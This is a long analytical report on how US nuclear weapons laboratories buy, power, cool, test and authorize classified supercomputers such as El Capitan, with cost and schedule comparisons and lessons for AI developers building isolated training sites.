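In the late 1990s, IBM could not finish the new node for Blue Pacific in time. The program accepted an older, slower node rather than admit a delay to Congress. IBM had to build three separate systems and link them, and the links were too slow for a weapons calculation to run across all three. The next machine, ASCI White, arrived with nodes that failed at random. Livermore refused to accept it, which left a machine worth about $100 million on IBM's books. After weeks, engineers traced the fault to the interposers, small connectors that carry signals between boards. IBM had to take apart every node to replace them all.

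Sequoia had two crises. Bent pins on its circuit boards could have cost IBM tens of millions of dollars, but the company found a way to repair them. Then technicians noticed reddish water in the cooling system. A supplier had sprayed too much paint on the pumps, and it was flaking off into the water. Livermore shut the machine down for weeks to flush the system. With El Capitan, a new DOE approval process for the lease caused delays that threatened the schedule.

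Livermore could avoid paying for a broken machine by withholding acceptance, but to get a working one it needed a manufacturer with the money and the will to fix its mistakes. When Livermore chose between IBM and SGI for Blue Pacific, the only strong vote for IBM came from a manager who cited its commitment and financial strength. McCoy and colleagues now credit him with foresight.

Livermore's technical knowledge also gave it leverage. IBM's Purple was going to cost about $230 million when Livermore's engineers assembled Thunder, an unclassified cluster, for less than $20 million. Thunder ranked second in the world in June 2004. Mark Seager, Livermore's chief system designer, estimated that a larger version with nearly Purple's speed would cost about $80 million. After renegotiation, Purple cost less than $150 million. In exchange, Livermore accepted a six-month delay in the demonstration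 and a peak speed of 93 teraFLOP/s instead of 100.

### Screening suppliers

Livermore's $18 million purchase from the British-owned Meiko set off an early dispute over using a foreign supplier. McCoy and colleagues describe political turbulence over security and national competitiveness, but they don't say who objected or what the laboratory did to satisfy the objectors. Livermore went ahead and used the machine until about 2002. McCoy and colleagues write that the episode foreshadowed issues with nearly every later system, including some over approvals.

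Federal law now sets some limits on who may sell to the laboratories. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019 bars agencies from buying telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. The act for 2014 gave the Secretary of Energy the power to exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems because of supply-chain risk, and to withhold the reasons. Inspecting the delivered hardware is a separate problem.

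The seller's nationality is also an unreliable indicator of where a part comes from. AMD and Nvidia are American companies, but TSMC manufactures their leading processors in Taiwan. Foreign suppliers are not automatically excluded, either, since Sandia is testing chips from an Israeli company for possible weapons work.

An air gap would prevent hidden circuitry in a tampered part from sending data out over the internet, but the circuitry could still corrupt results, stop the machine or weaken the controls that separate users. The laboratory would also have less help from the manufacturer in finding the fault.

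### Purchases under way

Two machines are on order for Los Alamos, Mission for classified work and Vision for unclassified research. Both will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, and NNSA expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. The first Vera Rubin server was due at Los Alamos for testing in summer 2026. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024), part of the request for Mission, follows the pattern of the CORAL purchases, with sections on benchmarks, early access systems and a design point for reducing risk.

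Buying standard parts can be much faster, as Lynx shows. The cluster combines Dell servers, Intel processors and a Cornelis network whose development the ASC program helped fund. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore*, Livermore announced the cluster in July 2025 and had it in production, partly for classified work, 11 months later. The three laboratories also save time by buying such clusters together. In its instructions to bidders for the current generation, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) asked for a single subcontract covering all three.

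Sandia is less confident about future supply. Steve Monk, who manages its high-performance computing team, told Reuters in May 2026 that he felt pressure from both the direction of chip design and the supply chain (Republic World, *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*). AI developers are buying up the available chips, and they have little use for the FP64 arithmetic that Sandia needs. Ian Cutress, an analyst at the consulting firm More Than Moore, said that the FP64 performance of Nvidia's Rubin chips had declined by some measures. Los Alamos has chosen Rubin chips for Mission.

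Nvidia's Daniel Ernst replied that the company remained committed to scientific computing and wanted a balanced chip that could run real scientific programs alongside AI. His reply does not directly answer the complaint, although the laboratories' own benchmarks also measure speed on real programs. AMD is releasing a version of its chips for scientific work.

Sandia has tested a system with chips from the Israeli company NextSilicon. The chips do FP64 arithmetic and reduce the energy used to move data to and from memory. In May, the system passed a set of general supercomputing tests. Sandia planned to decide in autumn 2026 whether to test it on problems that closely resemble its nuclear security work. James Laros, who oversees the tests, said the aim was to ensure Sandia could always get the chips it needs, even if the large companies lost interest.

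### What an AI developer could use

Nvidia and AMD already design their chips for AI developers, whose orders are far larger than a laboratory's. A developer therefore has less need to pay for basic chip development, although it might pay for security features that ordinary customers don't request. Its problem is that it depends on a few companies that also supply its competitors. Keeping a second supplier, as the laboratories do even when it is less efficient, would help reduce that dependence.

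The laboratories' schedule for leading machines is far too slow to copy. Los Alamos's requirements for Mission are dated September 2024, and the laboratory expects classified production to begin in March 2028, 42 months later. If the largest AI site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow 64-fold in that time. A standing contract for repeat orders of standard units, like the one for the commodity clusters, is a better model. A developer could qualify a design once, then order more units as money and power became available.

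The laboratories' acceptance tests would suit an isolated AI cluster well. The developer could write a stand-in training job with the same size and communication pattern as its real one, but which uses public text and reveals nothing about its methods. The job should run for weeks, since short benchmarks miss the random faults that delayed ASCI White. It should also run with every outside connection unplugged, to expose any software that needs to contact its manufacturer. The contract should separately count failures that need human action, as CORAL's did, because each repair at an isolated site requires someone with permission to be there.

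Supplier screening would be the hardest part to scale up. Colossus 2 has about ten times as many accelerators as El Capitan. The laboratories install a leading machine about once every three years and can give each one individual attention, but a developer that keeps expanding would receive new hardware and spares all year. It would need a permanent receiving operation that checks firmware against the manufacturer's signed versions, takes sample boards apart and records where every part goes. These checks would not reliably detect a change made inside a chip at the factory, so the developer would still have to trust its chip manufacturers.

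## Providing power, cooling and floor space

Livermore spent about $91 million to prepare Building 453, its existing main computing center, for El Capitan. The Exascale Computing Facility Modernization project, which took more than 15 years to plan and develop, raised the building's power supply from 45 to 85 MW. It also raised the cooling capacity from 10,000 to 28,000 tons, according to the laboratory. A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kW of heat, so 28,000 tons removes about 98 MW. Isolation had little effect on the engineering and mattered more for who could work inside the building.

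### Planning and approval

Planning for Building 453 began in 1997, when McCoy and Mark Seager used a whiteboard and Seager's wristwatch calculator to estimate that two future machines would need about 15 MW. McCoy and colleagues admit that the estimate was crude, but the planners allowed for error by choosing a site with few buried pipes and cables and a nearby parking lot that could later hold a substation.

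By 2014, Livermore's facility managers could see that the building would not have enough power for two exascale machines at once. They asked several manufacturers to estimate the weight, power and cooling needs of the next two machines, then due in 2023 and 2028. A new building would have cost about $350 million, which McCoy and colleagues think would have ended the plan. The budget for upgrading the existing building was $100 million.

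Even the upgrade needed its own line in the federal budget. Congress approved $23 million for the 2019 fiscal year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Kansas City Company Gets Livermore Design Contract to Support Future Exascale Computers* (2018). NNSA's construction officials had doubts about Livermore's ability to manage the project, and they put it through the agency's full process for major construction, which requires formal approvals from the first statement of need to completion.

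NNSA also had to decide whether the project needed a new environmental impact statement. Its *Supplement Analysis of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Final Site-wide Environmental Impact* (2017) concluded that a statement from 2005 already covered the effects. NNSA projected that the whole site would use 432,000 MWh of electricity a year, 2% below the 2005 projection. That is an average of 49 MW, but the analysis gives the same average for Building 453 alone, so the projection for the site was probably too low. The new cooling tower would use 110 million gallons of water a year. This would bring the laboratory's annual use to 351 million gallons, based on its average for 2012–2016, compared with the 297 million projected in 2005. NNSA accepted the increase because the water suppliers had enough capacity.

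The dates below come from these documents, as well as HigherGov's *Exascale Computer Facility Modernization* (2019), which reproduces Livermore's notice to builders, and announcements by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and NNSA (2022).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 2014 | Facility managers identify the shortage of power and cooling |
| December 2017 | NNSA completes its environmental analysis |
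| November 2018 | Burns & McDonnell announces its contract to design the upgrade |
| January 2019 | Livermore looks for builders |
| June 2020 | Livermore announces the start of construction |
| 2021 | Livermore begins connecting early El Capitan systems |
| Late 2021 | Construction ends, according to McCoy and colleagues |
| May 2022 | NNSA formally approves completion |
| October 2024 | Livermore accepts El Capitan |

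LLNL reports that the project finished nine months early and $9 million under budget, despite the pandemic, wildfires and supply problems.

### What the contractors built

Most of the work took place outdoors, on about 3.5 acres beside the building. Contractors extended a 115-kilovolt line to a new substation on a former parking lot. Its transformers reduce the voltage to 13.8 kilovolts, and more transformers in the basement of Building 453 reduce it to 480 volts. Switchgear, a set of large switches and circuit breakers, can disconnect a faulty section without shutting down the rest.

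NNSA planned two main transformers so that one could take over if the other failed. Large transformers can take a long time to replace. Burns & McDonnell describes a similar precaution on the power lines, where two parallel feeds share a single set of poles. The second feed protects against the failure of one line, but an accident that brought down a pole could cut both. A shortage of replacement poles threatened the schedule until Livermore got some through a nearby utility.

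The project added no floor space. Building 453 already had two large computer rooms without pillars, totaling about 48,000 square feet. However, dense liquid-cooled machines are heavy, and the planners needed a floor that could carry at least 315 pounds per square foot. The existing floor was designed for 250, so they planned to strengthen the beams and foundations under part of it to carry 500.

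### Running two machines at once

Installing a leading machine takes about a year, and the weapons program can't stop work while it waits. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow for about 18 months with both the old and new machines in place. NNSA also wanted the option of keeping two leading machines at Livermore for longer, in case it decided to consolidate them at one laboratory.

This explains why the planners set 85 MW as the minimum, with a goal of 110 MW. The purchase terms allowed El Capitan up to 40 MW, and two machines of that size would need 80 MW. El Capitan turned out to draw 34.8 MW at its peak, which leaves about 50 MW for its successor and the building's other equipment. The changeover from Sierra needed less power, about 42 MW for the two machines together, because Sierra drew only about 7.4 MW on the HPL benchmark.

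The power and cooling had to be ready long before El Capitan because Livermore used them to test its early systems. Staff also had to install and test the pipes and electrical connections particular to El Capitan after the main project was finished, as Auten and Epperly describe. The machine was late, and much of the new capacity went unused for more than two years. A late building would have been worse, because it would have left a $600 million computer in storage while its chips lost value.

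An AI developer probably couldn't afford to copy this arrangement at full scale. Keeping room for a complete second machine at a 1,000 MW site would mean leaving another 1,000 MW idle for years. The developer could instead replace its chips one hall at a time, which would require spare capacity for only one hall.

### From the chip to the cooling tower

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. In a building like Livermore's, the heat passes through several separate loops of liquid:

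1. Coolant flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks pressed against the processors, and absorbs their heat.
2. The coolant flows to a cooling distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger. Thin metal walls let the heat pass into the building's water without the two liquids mixing.
3. The building's water carries the heat through pipes to a pump house outside.
4. A second heat exchanger passes the heat to the water that circulates through the cooling tower.
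5. The tower exposes this water to moving air. A small part evaporates and carries the heat away, and the rest returns to collect more.

Some of Livermore's machines take the building's water directly. Data Center Dynamics reported that the laboratory was using more coolant distribution units, which keep a machine's water in a separate loop, because manufacturers want to control the water that touches their equipment. Separate loops also limit the spread of contamination, such as the paint that shut down Sequoia.

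If the cooling water warms by 10°C as it passes through the machine, removing 34.8 MW takes about 830 liters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in 50 minutes. The same water circulates continuously, so the laboratory only has to replace what the tower loses. NNSA's expected 110 million gallons a year would remove about 30 MW around the clock if nearly all of it evaporated.

According to Burns & McDonnell, the system supplies water at 86°F (30°C). Processors run much hotter than that, so the water can cool them, and outdoor air can usually bring it back to 86°F without refrigeration, which saves a lot of electricity. The planners required that cooling and other overhead add no more than 8% to the power used for computing.

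### Sudden changes in power draw

A job that uses a whole machine makes thousands of processors speed up and slow down together. If the job crashes, they all stop at almost the same moment, and El Capitan's power demand could plausibly fall by 20 MW in less than a second. Power stations cannot reduce their output that quickly, so the voltage near the site rises and generators across the grid speed up slightly until their controls respond.

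AI training causes such swings more often because the processors alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often every few seconds, and pause together to save checkpoints. Meta reported that training Llama 3 caused swings of tens of megawatts, which strained the grid. Regular swings can be worse than a single large one because they may match a frequency at which the grid's generators tend to oscillate.

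The federal substation that serves Livermore can deliver about 450 MW, so a swing of 20 MW is about 4% of its capacity. At a 1,000 MW site, a drop of the same proportion of the computing load would be nearly 600 MW, about the output of a large power station. The operator would need batteries or capacitors to absorb the swings, or software that starts and stops jobs gradually. Some developers keep the processors busy with meaningless calculations during pauses, which steadies demand but wastes electricity.

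The cooling system has more time to react because the water in its pipes warms slowly. Its pumps and fans still need controls that adjust to the load, and at an isolated site those controls should not depend on a manufacturer's remote monitoring service.

### Building inside a guarded laboratory

Livermore already had land, guards, secure computer rooms and a federal power connection. It also had an environmental statement that anticipated growth, and a workforce that had shrunk instead of growing as expected. The project therefore avoided many of the delays that a new data center faces. The new plant needed only two permanent employees.

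The guarded site made construction harder in other ways. NNSA expected between 25 and 155 workers at a time, and 4,700 truck trips over two years. Most of the workers were in the utility yard, but those who reinforced the floor or installed transformers in the basement were in a building with classified machines, where anyone without a clearance needs an escort. NNSA's published costs do not list escorts separately, so it is hard to say how much the security rules added.

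A developer building on empty land could let ordinary construction crews finish each hall before sensitive equipment arrives, but would then have to inspect the hall for hidden devices. Later expansion would be harder because crews would be working beside machines that held model weights.

Los Alamos took a similar approach with the building that houses its classified supercomputers. The Next Platform reports that the laboratory's cooling project was projected in 2018 to cost about $100 million, and finished ten months early and $20 million under budget. The project prepared the building for Crossroads and later machines. Data Center Dynamics describes new warm-water cooling towers that reportedly doubled the building's cooling capacity. The building was about 20 years old, which suggests that a secure hall can outlast several generations of computers if there is room to expand the plant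 around it.

Sandia has needed less, because the program's leading machines now go to Livermore and Los Alamos. It installed Astra, a prototype with Arm processors, in an extension of the building that had housed its Red Storm machine. Livermore has also used extensions for smaller systems. LLNL's *Building 654* (2022) describes a modular computing building that opened in 2016 and was gaining 12,000 square feet.

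### What 300 MW or 1,000 MW would cost

Livermore paid about $91 million for 40 MW of extra capacity, or $2.3 million per megawatt. The $350 million estimate for a new building works out to more per megawatt, but McCoy and colleagues do not say how much power that building would have had. Its cost per megawatt in the table is therefore calculated using either 85 MW, the capacity of the upgraded building, or 40 MW, the amount the upgrade added.

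| Basis | Cost per MW | 300 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade, $91 million for 40 MW | $2.3 million | $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| New building, $350 million for 85 MW | $4.1 million | $1.2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| New building, $350 million for 40 MW | $8.8 million | $2.6 billion | $8.8 billion |

The first row is almost certainly too low for a new site, since it leaves out the building, the land, the guards and the grid connection. Livermore's share of the substation was more than enough for another 40 MW, but 300 MW would take two-thirds of the substation's total capacity, and 1,000 MW is more than twice what it can deliver. A site of that size would need new transmission lines and perhaps its own power station.

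Water would run short at about the same point. At Livermore's rate of water use per megawatt, removing 300 MW of heat by evaporation would take about 3 million gallons a day, slightly more than the laboratory's entire water system can supply. Removing 1,000 MW would take about 10 million gallons a day. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, use far less water but need more space and electricity.

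Livermore's good record on cost is also a weak basis for a forecast. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that overruns on major NNSA projects under construction were often associated with weak management by the laboratories' contractors, poor work by suppliers or rising prices. Electrical equipment has become more expensive since Livermore placed its orders. But building many halls would help keep costs down, because a developer could reuse one design and order parts in bulk.

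Livermore's construction time can't be scaled up in proportion to power, because commercial builders work on many halls at once. The Livermore project took about 23 months from the announced start of construction to formal approval, or 17 days per megawatt. At that pace, 300 MW would take 14 years and 1,000 MW would take 48. By Epoch AI's estimates, the New Carlisle site added 411 MW in the ten months to October 2026, which is about as much each month as the entire Livermore project added.

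Livermore's slowest steps came before construction. At least six years passed between when managers recognized the shortage and when building began, and much of that time went on budgets and approvals. A private developer would not need a line in the federal budget, but it would still need federal agreement to build on a laboratory's land. Livermore's narrow margins in 2017 suggest that a much larger project there would require a full environmental impact statement. NNSA has since introduced a simpler process for construction that involves no nuclear material, and according to LLNL, Livermore's new network building was one of the first large projects to benefit.

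Even the highest estimate in the table is small compared with the cost of the chips. Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle come to about $38 million per megawatt for the whole site, including its computers. Isolation could add substantially to the cost of the buildings without changing the total much. A delay would matter more because it would leave the chips idle.

### AI data centers on DOE land

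In April 2025, DOE asked companies for ideas about building AI data centers at 16 of its sites, including Los Alamos and Sandia. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah in Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It began inviting proposals from developers that autumn.

DOE intended these offers for commercial data centers that companies would pay for and run themselves, and it did not reserve any of the four sites for isolated use. The sites still have advantages for an isolated project, because DOE has long guarded sensitive work there and some of them have power lines built for large industrial plants. A developer that wanted an air gap would have to pay for the secure halls and cleared staff itself.

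## Testing the machine in the open and moving it to the classified network

Livermore ran El Capitan on an unclassified network for about nine months before moving it to the classified one in March 2025. The laboratories have handled several of their largest computers this way. They install and debug a new machine on an unclassified network, where the manufacturer's engineers can work on it without clearances and outside researchers can try demanding programs. They then move it to the classified network, where it stays until they retire it.

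The first machine of a new design nearly always has faults. Mark Seager told McCoy and colleagues that the Meiko computer's many hardware and software problems were typical. Meiko's engineers had to be escorted. Testing a machine in the open first lets the manufacturer find such problems before its engineers need escorts.

### El Capitan's timeline

The table's dates up to acceptance come from LeGendre and Bertsch. The date the move began comes from *El Capitan Systems*, a set of slides for users by England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025), and the date it ended comes from NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025). Compute blades are the trays of processors that slide into the machine's cabinets.

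| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First compute blades arrive | March 2024 | |
| Last compute blade arrives | May 2024 | 2 months |
| Administrators get access | June 2024 | 1 month |
| Livermore accepts the machine | October 2024 | 4 months |
| Move to the SCF begins | 17 March 2025 | 5 months |
| Machine is on the SCF | End of March 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Production begins | Late September 2025 | 6 months |

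Production means that projects have an agreed share of the machine's time and can plan around it. In March 2025, Livermore expected production to begin in September. *El Capitan Systems Getting Started Workshop* (Pankajakshan, Day and colleagues, 2025) gave the date as 22 September, the start of a six-month round of projects called ATCC-20. Slides from *LC User Meeting* show El Capitan in that round on 14 October (Gonsiorowski, 2025) and in the next round (Gonsiorowski, 2026). Production therefore began on or shortly after the planned date, 18 months after the first blades arrived.

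Livermore also moved the machine to the classified network on time, after years of delay in the purchase. Isolation affects this part of the work most. In December 2024, Livermore officials had told reporters to expect the move in mid-March, according to Salem (2024), in *Wrap up*.

During the open period, El Capitan was on the Collaboration Zone, the less restricted of Livermore's two unclassified zones. Its early users included a team that built a tsunami warning system and won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for work on supercomputers. LLNL (2026) claims that the warning system is 10 billion times faster than existing methods. Public projects like this give the laboratory good publicity and put real programs on the machine while its engineers can still investigate problems freely.

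### The move itself

The computer almost certainly stayed in the same room. El Capitan fills 87 liquid-cooled cabinets, but it connects to the rest of the laboratory through a limited number of links. The diagram by Pankajakshan and colleagues shows four routers linking it to the classified network, and separate links to storage. Staff could switch these connections over without taking the cabinets apart, which helps explain why the move took only about two weeks.

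The main file system restarted empty. England and colleagues warned users that Livermore would preserve none of their data, so users had to copy anything they needed beforehand. The slides give no reason, but starting empty means nobody has to inspect up to 401 petabytes of files from an open network before people on the classified side can trust them.

Livermore then checked that everything still worked, with the help of a small group it called "Friendly Early Users". Programmers from the three laboratories began adapting their classified codes to the machine and confirming that the results were correct. They could not have done this earlier on El Capitan, although they had practiced somewhat on a small early system on the classified network. The manufacturer also still had development work to do. Other users could explore the machine, but Livermore did not promise them a set amount of time.

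Hill's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) reports that programmers needed 12 to 41 times less staff time to get four large codes running on an early El Capitan system than on Sierra. Hill credits RAJA, a Livermore library that lets the same program run on different manufacturers' processors. But programmers had already done the hardest part for Sierra, when they rewrote their codes for graphics processors, so the comparison somewhat overstates the library's benefit.

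Some unclassified work continued after the move. Livermore planned to finish its Gordon Bell entries by the 15 April deadline, when El Capitan would already be on the SCF. The machine's HPL score has also risen, from the 1.742 exaFLOP/s that NNSA reported for June 2025 to 1.809. Livermore presumably made the faster run on the classified side and then released the result. A machine can still produce public results after it moves, but each one has to leave the classified network through a controlled transfer.

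### What Livermore had to demonstrate

The ASC program set a formal milestone to certify that El Capitan was ready for the classified environment. LeGendre and Bertsch list its requirements:

- HPE had delivered all the hardware and substantially finished installing it.
- The basic system software worked.
- HPE had completed benchmarks and application tests on site.
- Livermore had documented its plans for user support and shared them with the other two laboratories.
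- At least three unclassified ASC codes had run on the machine.
- The machine was ready for staff to begin integrating it with Livermore's other systems.

The three laboratories also had to review the evidence. Permission to handle classified data is a separate matter, which depends on a security approval.

The written summary for the milestone dates from July 2025, four months after the move, so it is better evidence of what Livermore had done than of what could have stopped the move. The requirement for three codes was also modest. The largest demonstration used only a little over a third of the machine. The listed requirements did not include running an application on every node or for weeks at a time, although the purchase contract set its own reliability targets.

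The first classified work that NNSA has described was for the annual assessment of the weapons. By August 2025, Livermore's designers had run several highly detailed three-dimensional simulations, along with medium-resolution ensembles (sets of simulations with slightly different inputs). According to NNSA, the results came back quickly enough to inform that year's assessment. El Capitan was therefore doing part of its main job in the six months after the move, before production officially began.

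### Earlier moves

Sequoia followed the same path 12 years earlier. *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (Johnston, 2013) reports that NNSA announced in April 2013 that the move was complete, a little over a year after delivery. IBM's computer scientists and the laboratories' researchers had used the open period to fix bugs and tune the system. Los Alamos ran simulations of turbulence, Sandia studied the metal tantalum, and Livermore simulated the electrical activity of a human heart. One simulation of lasers striking plasma used all 1,572,864 of Sequoia's processor cores, so at least some of the open work tested the whole machine.

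Sierra was already running benchmarks in June 2018, when Newswise's *TOP500 revealed* reported that it was the third-fastest computer in the world. Livermore accepted the machine that October, and classified production was due to begin early the next year, according to I-Connect007's *Sierra Reaches Higher Altitudes, Takes No. 2 Spot on List*. insideHPC's *Sierra* (Neely, 2019) describes months of open science before the move to the classified network, including work on earthquakes, cancer and the lifetime of the neutron.

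Los Alamos tested Venado, a machine it built with AI in mind, in the open before moving it to the classified network. The laboratory opened Venado in April 2024 and always planned to move it, according to LANL's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). The move was under way or about to begin on 1 May 2025 and was complete by 28 August, when LANL's *Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models on the Venado supercomputer* (2025) announced that OpenAI's models were running there.

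| Machine | In use in the open from | On the classified side | Approximate time in the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | Early 2012 | April 2013 | 13–15 months |
| Sierra | June 2018 or earlier | Early 2019 | At least 7 months |
| Venado | April 2024 | May–August 2025 | 13–16 months |
| El Capitan | June 2024 | March 2025 | 9 months |

These figures are only roughly comparable because Sequoia's period starts with delivery, Sierra's with its first public benchmark and Venado's with an opening ceremony. The figures also include time the laboratories chose to spend on open science, so they do not measure how long debugging alone takes.

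### The unclassified twins

Once a machine moves to the classified network, the manufacturer and outside researchers lose easy access to it. Livermore therefore keeps smaller machines of the same design on its open networks. Tuolumne, El Capitan's main counterpart, is in the Collaboration Zone. It has 1,152 nodes and a peak of 288 petaFLOP/s, about a tenth of El Capitan's. A smaller counterpart, RZAdams, is in the Restricted Zone.

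Sierra's main twin, Lassen, was relatively larger. Lassen's HPL score was 18.2 petaFLOP/s and Sierra's was 94.6, according to HPCwire's *LLNL's Lassen Supercomputer Leaps to No. 10 on TOP500 List* (2019), so Lassen was about a fifth as fast. Sequoia's twin, Vulcan, had a quarter of Sequoia's peak speed. Livermore's open twins have thus become proportionally smaller as the classified machines have grown. Livermore had retired Sierra, Lassen and a smaller twin, RZAnsel, by October 2025.

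The twins are useful both before and after the classified machine is ready. Draeger (2025) says in *El Capitan Update* that Tuolumne gave programmers their first access to more than a handful of nodes. It also gives scientists outside the weapons program a fast machine they can keep using after El Capitan's move. Livermore invites users of El Capitan, Tuolumne and RZAdams to the same monthly meetings, according to LLNL's *Announcements & Presentations*, so people on the open and classified sides can compare problems they are free to discuss.

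Livermore also puts a small early system on the classified side. LLNL's *Using El Capitan Systems* lists El Capitan's early systems as Tioga in the Collaboration Zone, RZVernal in the Restricted Zone and Tenaya on the SCF. Sierra had a similar set. Its classified early system, Shark, let weapons programmers try their codes before the full machine was available, according to LLNL's *Level-2 Milestone 6007*.

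Work on the open machine still faces some limits on disclosure. Some of El Capitan's system software is a pre-release version, and Livermore asks people who use such software to submit their results for review before publishing them, even if they ran their work on Tuolumne. The manufacturer also has secrets to protect, and Pankajakshan and colleagues note that full explanations of some of the machine's behavior require a non-disclosure agreement.

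### Reproducing a classified fault

If a weapons code crashes on El Capitan and the fault seems to be in HPE's software, the programmer can't send HPE the code or its input. A common solution is to write a reproducer, a short program that triggers the same fault without the sensitive material. The programmer removes parts of the original until only the operations that cause the crash are left, then recreates them on Tuolumne or RZAdams with invented data. HPE's engineers can run this version, and Livermore can bring their fix back to the classified side. The description of the fault may also need a classification review before it leaves the classified side.

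Livermore's software makes it easier to report some bugs to HPE. The laboratory adds its own layer to HPE's compilers, which turn source code into a working program. The layer corrects common mistakes and works around known bugs, but it also hides what HPE's software is doing. Programmers can bypass it, which LeGendre and Bertsch call "ideal for reproducing bugs". If the program still fails without the layer, Livermore's additions are not the cause, and HPE can test the example on its own equipment.

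A small twin cannot reproduce every fault. No job on Tuolumne can use more than 1,152 nodes, but Hill shows an odd result from Ares at about 8,000 nodes, which the team blamed on a bad node, and one from Marbl, another physics code, at about 10,000 nodes, which probably came from a known problem with messages between nodes. Other faults might depend on a particular shape or material in the classified input that nobody can copy to the open side. Engineers have to find both kinds of fault on El Capitan, with cleared or escorted staff and less help from colleagues at the manufacturer.

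### Deciding what an AI developer can run in the open

Open testing may suit AI training even better than it suits weapons simulation. Public benchmarks are only a rough substitute for weapons codes, but training a language model of a published design on public text uses the processors, network and storage in nearly the same way as training a secret model of the same size. Livermore already provides versions of PyTorch, a widely used public program for training AI models, that it has tuned for El Capitan and its twins.

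The developer's own training code is a harder case. It contains methods that a competitor could use to improve every later model, so a thief might value it as much as the weights. If the developer keeps this code off the open machine, some faults will appear only after the move, when they are harder to fix. A good compromise, based on Shark and Tenaya, would be for the developer to build a small isolated cluster first and debug its private code there, while engineers test the main machine with public code.

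Weights need a stricter rule. At the start of training they are random numbers and not worth stealing, but they become valuable well before a long run ends. At 40% utilization, El Capitan could have done about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP during its nine months in the open, four-fifths of Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. A much larger site could do as much computation in days. Erasing the storage before the move would not recover a copy that someone had already taken. A developer should therefore treat any weights on the open side as public and not use its private methods or data to train them.

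An attacker might also have left behind something that erasing storage doesn't remove. Network cards, drives and circuit boards contain firmware, small built-in programs that can survive when staff erase the disks and reinstall the operating system. A machine isolated after months on an open network would need trusted copies of all its firmware. An air gap would not stop altered firmware from doing harm, just as it would not stop a tampered part.

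Nine months would also be too expensive for most developers. Spread evenly over five years, the estimated $47 billion cost of a site like Colossus 2 comes to about $7 billion for nine months and about $360 million for a two-week move. These figures are somewhat high because the buildings last longer than the chips. The developer could reduce the loss by moving one hall at a time, testing each new hall in the open for a few weeks before connecting it to the isolated network. It would have to keep the halls still under test completely disconnected from those already moved. Engineers would then have to work on the isolated network to find faults that appear only when all the halls run together.

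A twin a tenth the size of Colossus 2 would need about 44,000 processors, nearly as many as El Capitan has, and cost about $4.7 billion. A weapons laboratory could not justify spending that much on a machine for debugging, but a commercial developer needs internet-connected machines anyway to serve its customers. If it bought the same design for isolated training and for serving customers, and kept part of the customer-facing site free for tests, it would have an unclassified twin at little extra cost.

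## Getting authorization for classified work and being inspected

Before El Capitan could handle classified data, a federal official had to accept its remaining security risk in writing. This approval is called an authorization to operate, and the company that runs Livermore for the government cannot give it. LeGendre and Bertsch do not mention the authorization in their account of the machine's readiness, but they report that classified users were running jobs by July 2025, so an official must have signed it by then. The process makes clear who is responsible for a classified machine, but the government keeps most inspection results secret, so it is much harder to find out how well the machine is protected.

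### The rules in force

DOE treats all its classified computers as national security systems, the legal category for government systems that hold classified information or support military and intelligence work. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), a group of senior officials from several agencies, sets standards for them. The Department of Energy (2024) adds rules in Order 205.1D, and NNSA supplements these in its directive SD 205.1A. NNSA's *SD 205.1, Baseline Cybersecurity Program* (2017) summarizes that directive's previous edition, which combined CNSS and DOE requirements with those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

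An order binds a laboratory's contractor only after DOE adds it to the contract. The public contract amendments show which edition of each order applies. The table lists the main security rules in the Los Alamos contract as of January 2026, taken from these amendments (Department of Energy, 2026; for Order 205.1D, Department of Energy, 2025).

| Rule | Date of edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| DOE Order 205.1D | April 2024 | Cybersecurity across DOE |
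| NNSA SD 205.1A, Change 1 | April 2025 | NNSA's additional cybersecurity rules |
| DOE Order 470.5A | December 2024 | Insider threats |
| DOE Order 470.6, Change 1 | January 2017 | Eavesdropping, stray signals and wireless devices |
| DOE Order 471.6, Change 4 | August 2023 | Handling classified information |
| DOE Order 472.2A, Change 1 | October 2024 | Clearances |
| DOE Order 473.1A | August 2021 | Physical protection |
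| DOE Order 473.2A | August 2021 | Guard forces |

Amending the contract to include a DOE order can take more than a year after DOE approves the order. Order 205.1D took five months, and the order on insider threats took 13.

The national rules are also changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (June 2026) re-established the CNSS and made NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems unless the CNSS decides otherwise. It also rescinded an earlier memorandum, NSM-8, which DOE's order still cites for the process of granting exceptions to the encryption rules. The CNSS had until about 10 September to review all its policies, and then another 90 days to withdraw or revise them. Anyone planning a classified system should check for new editions of the standards described below.

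### From categorization to approval

The authorization process follows NIST's Risk Management Framework, which agencies across the federal government use.

The laboratory first categorizes the system under CNSSI 1253, the national instruction for this step. It rates the harm that would follow if someone read the data (confidentiality), altered it (integrity) or made it unavailable (availability). Each rating is low, moderate or high, which allows 27 combinations. A laboratory might rate a weapons machine high for confidentiality and integrity but only moderate for availability, because a day without simulations does little lasting harm.

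The ratings determine a starting list of controls, which are individual safeguards such as locking an account after several wrong passwords. NIST's catalogue has more than a thousand of them. The laboratory can add or remove controls to suit the system, but it has less freedom with some. For example, DOE's order requires users to log in with more than a password, and it requires encryption for data in storage and in transit. Nobody may authorize a new classified system that lacks approved encryption, even if it is on an air-gapped network.

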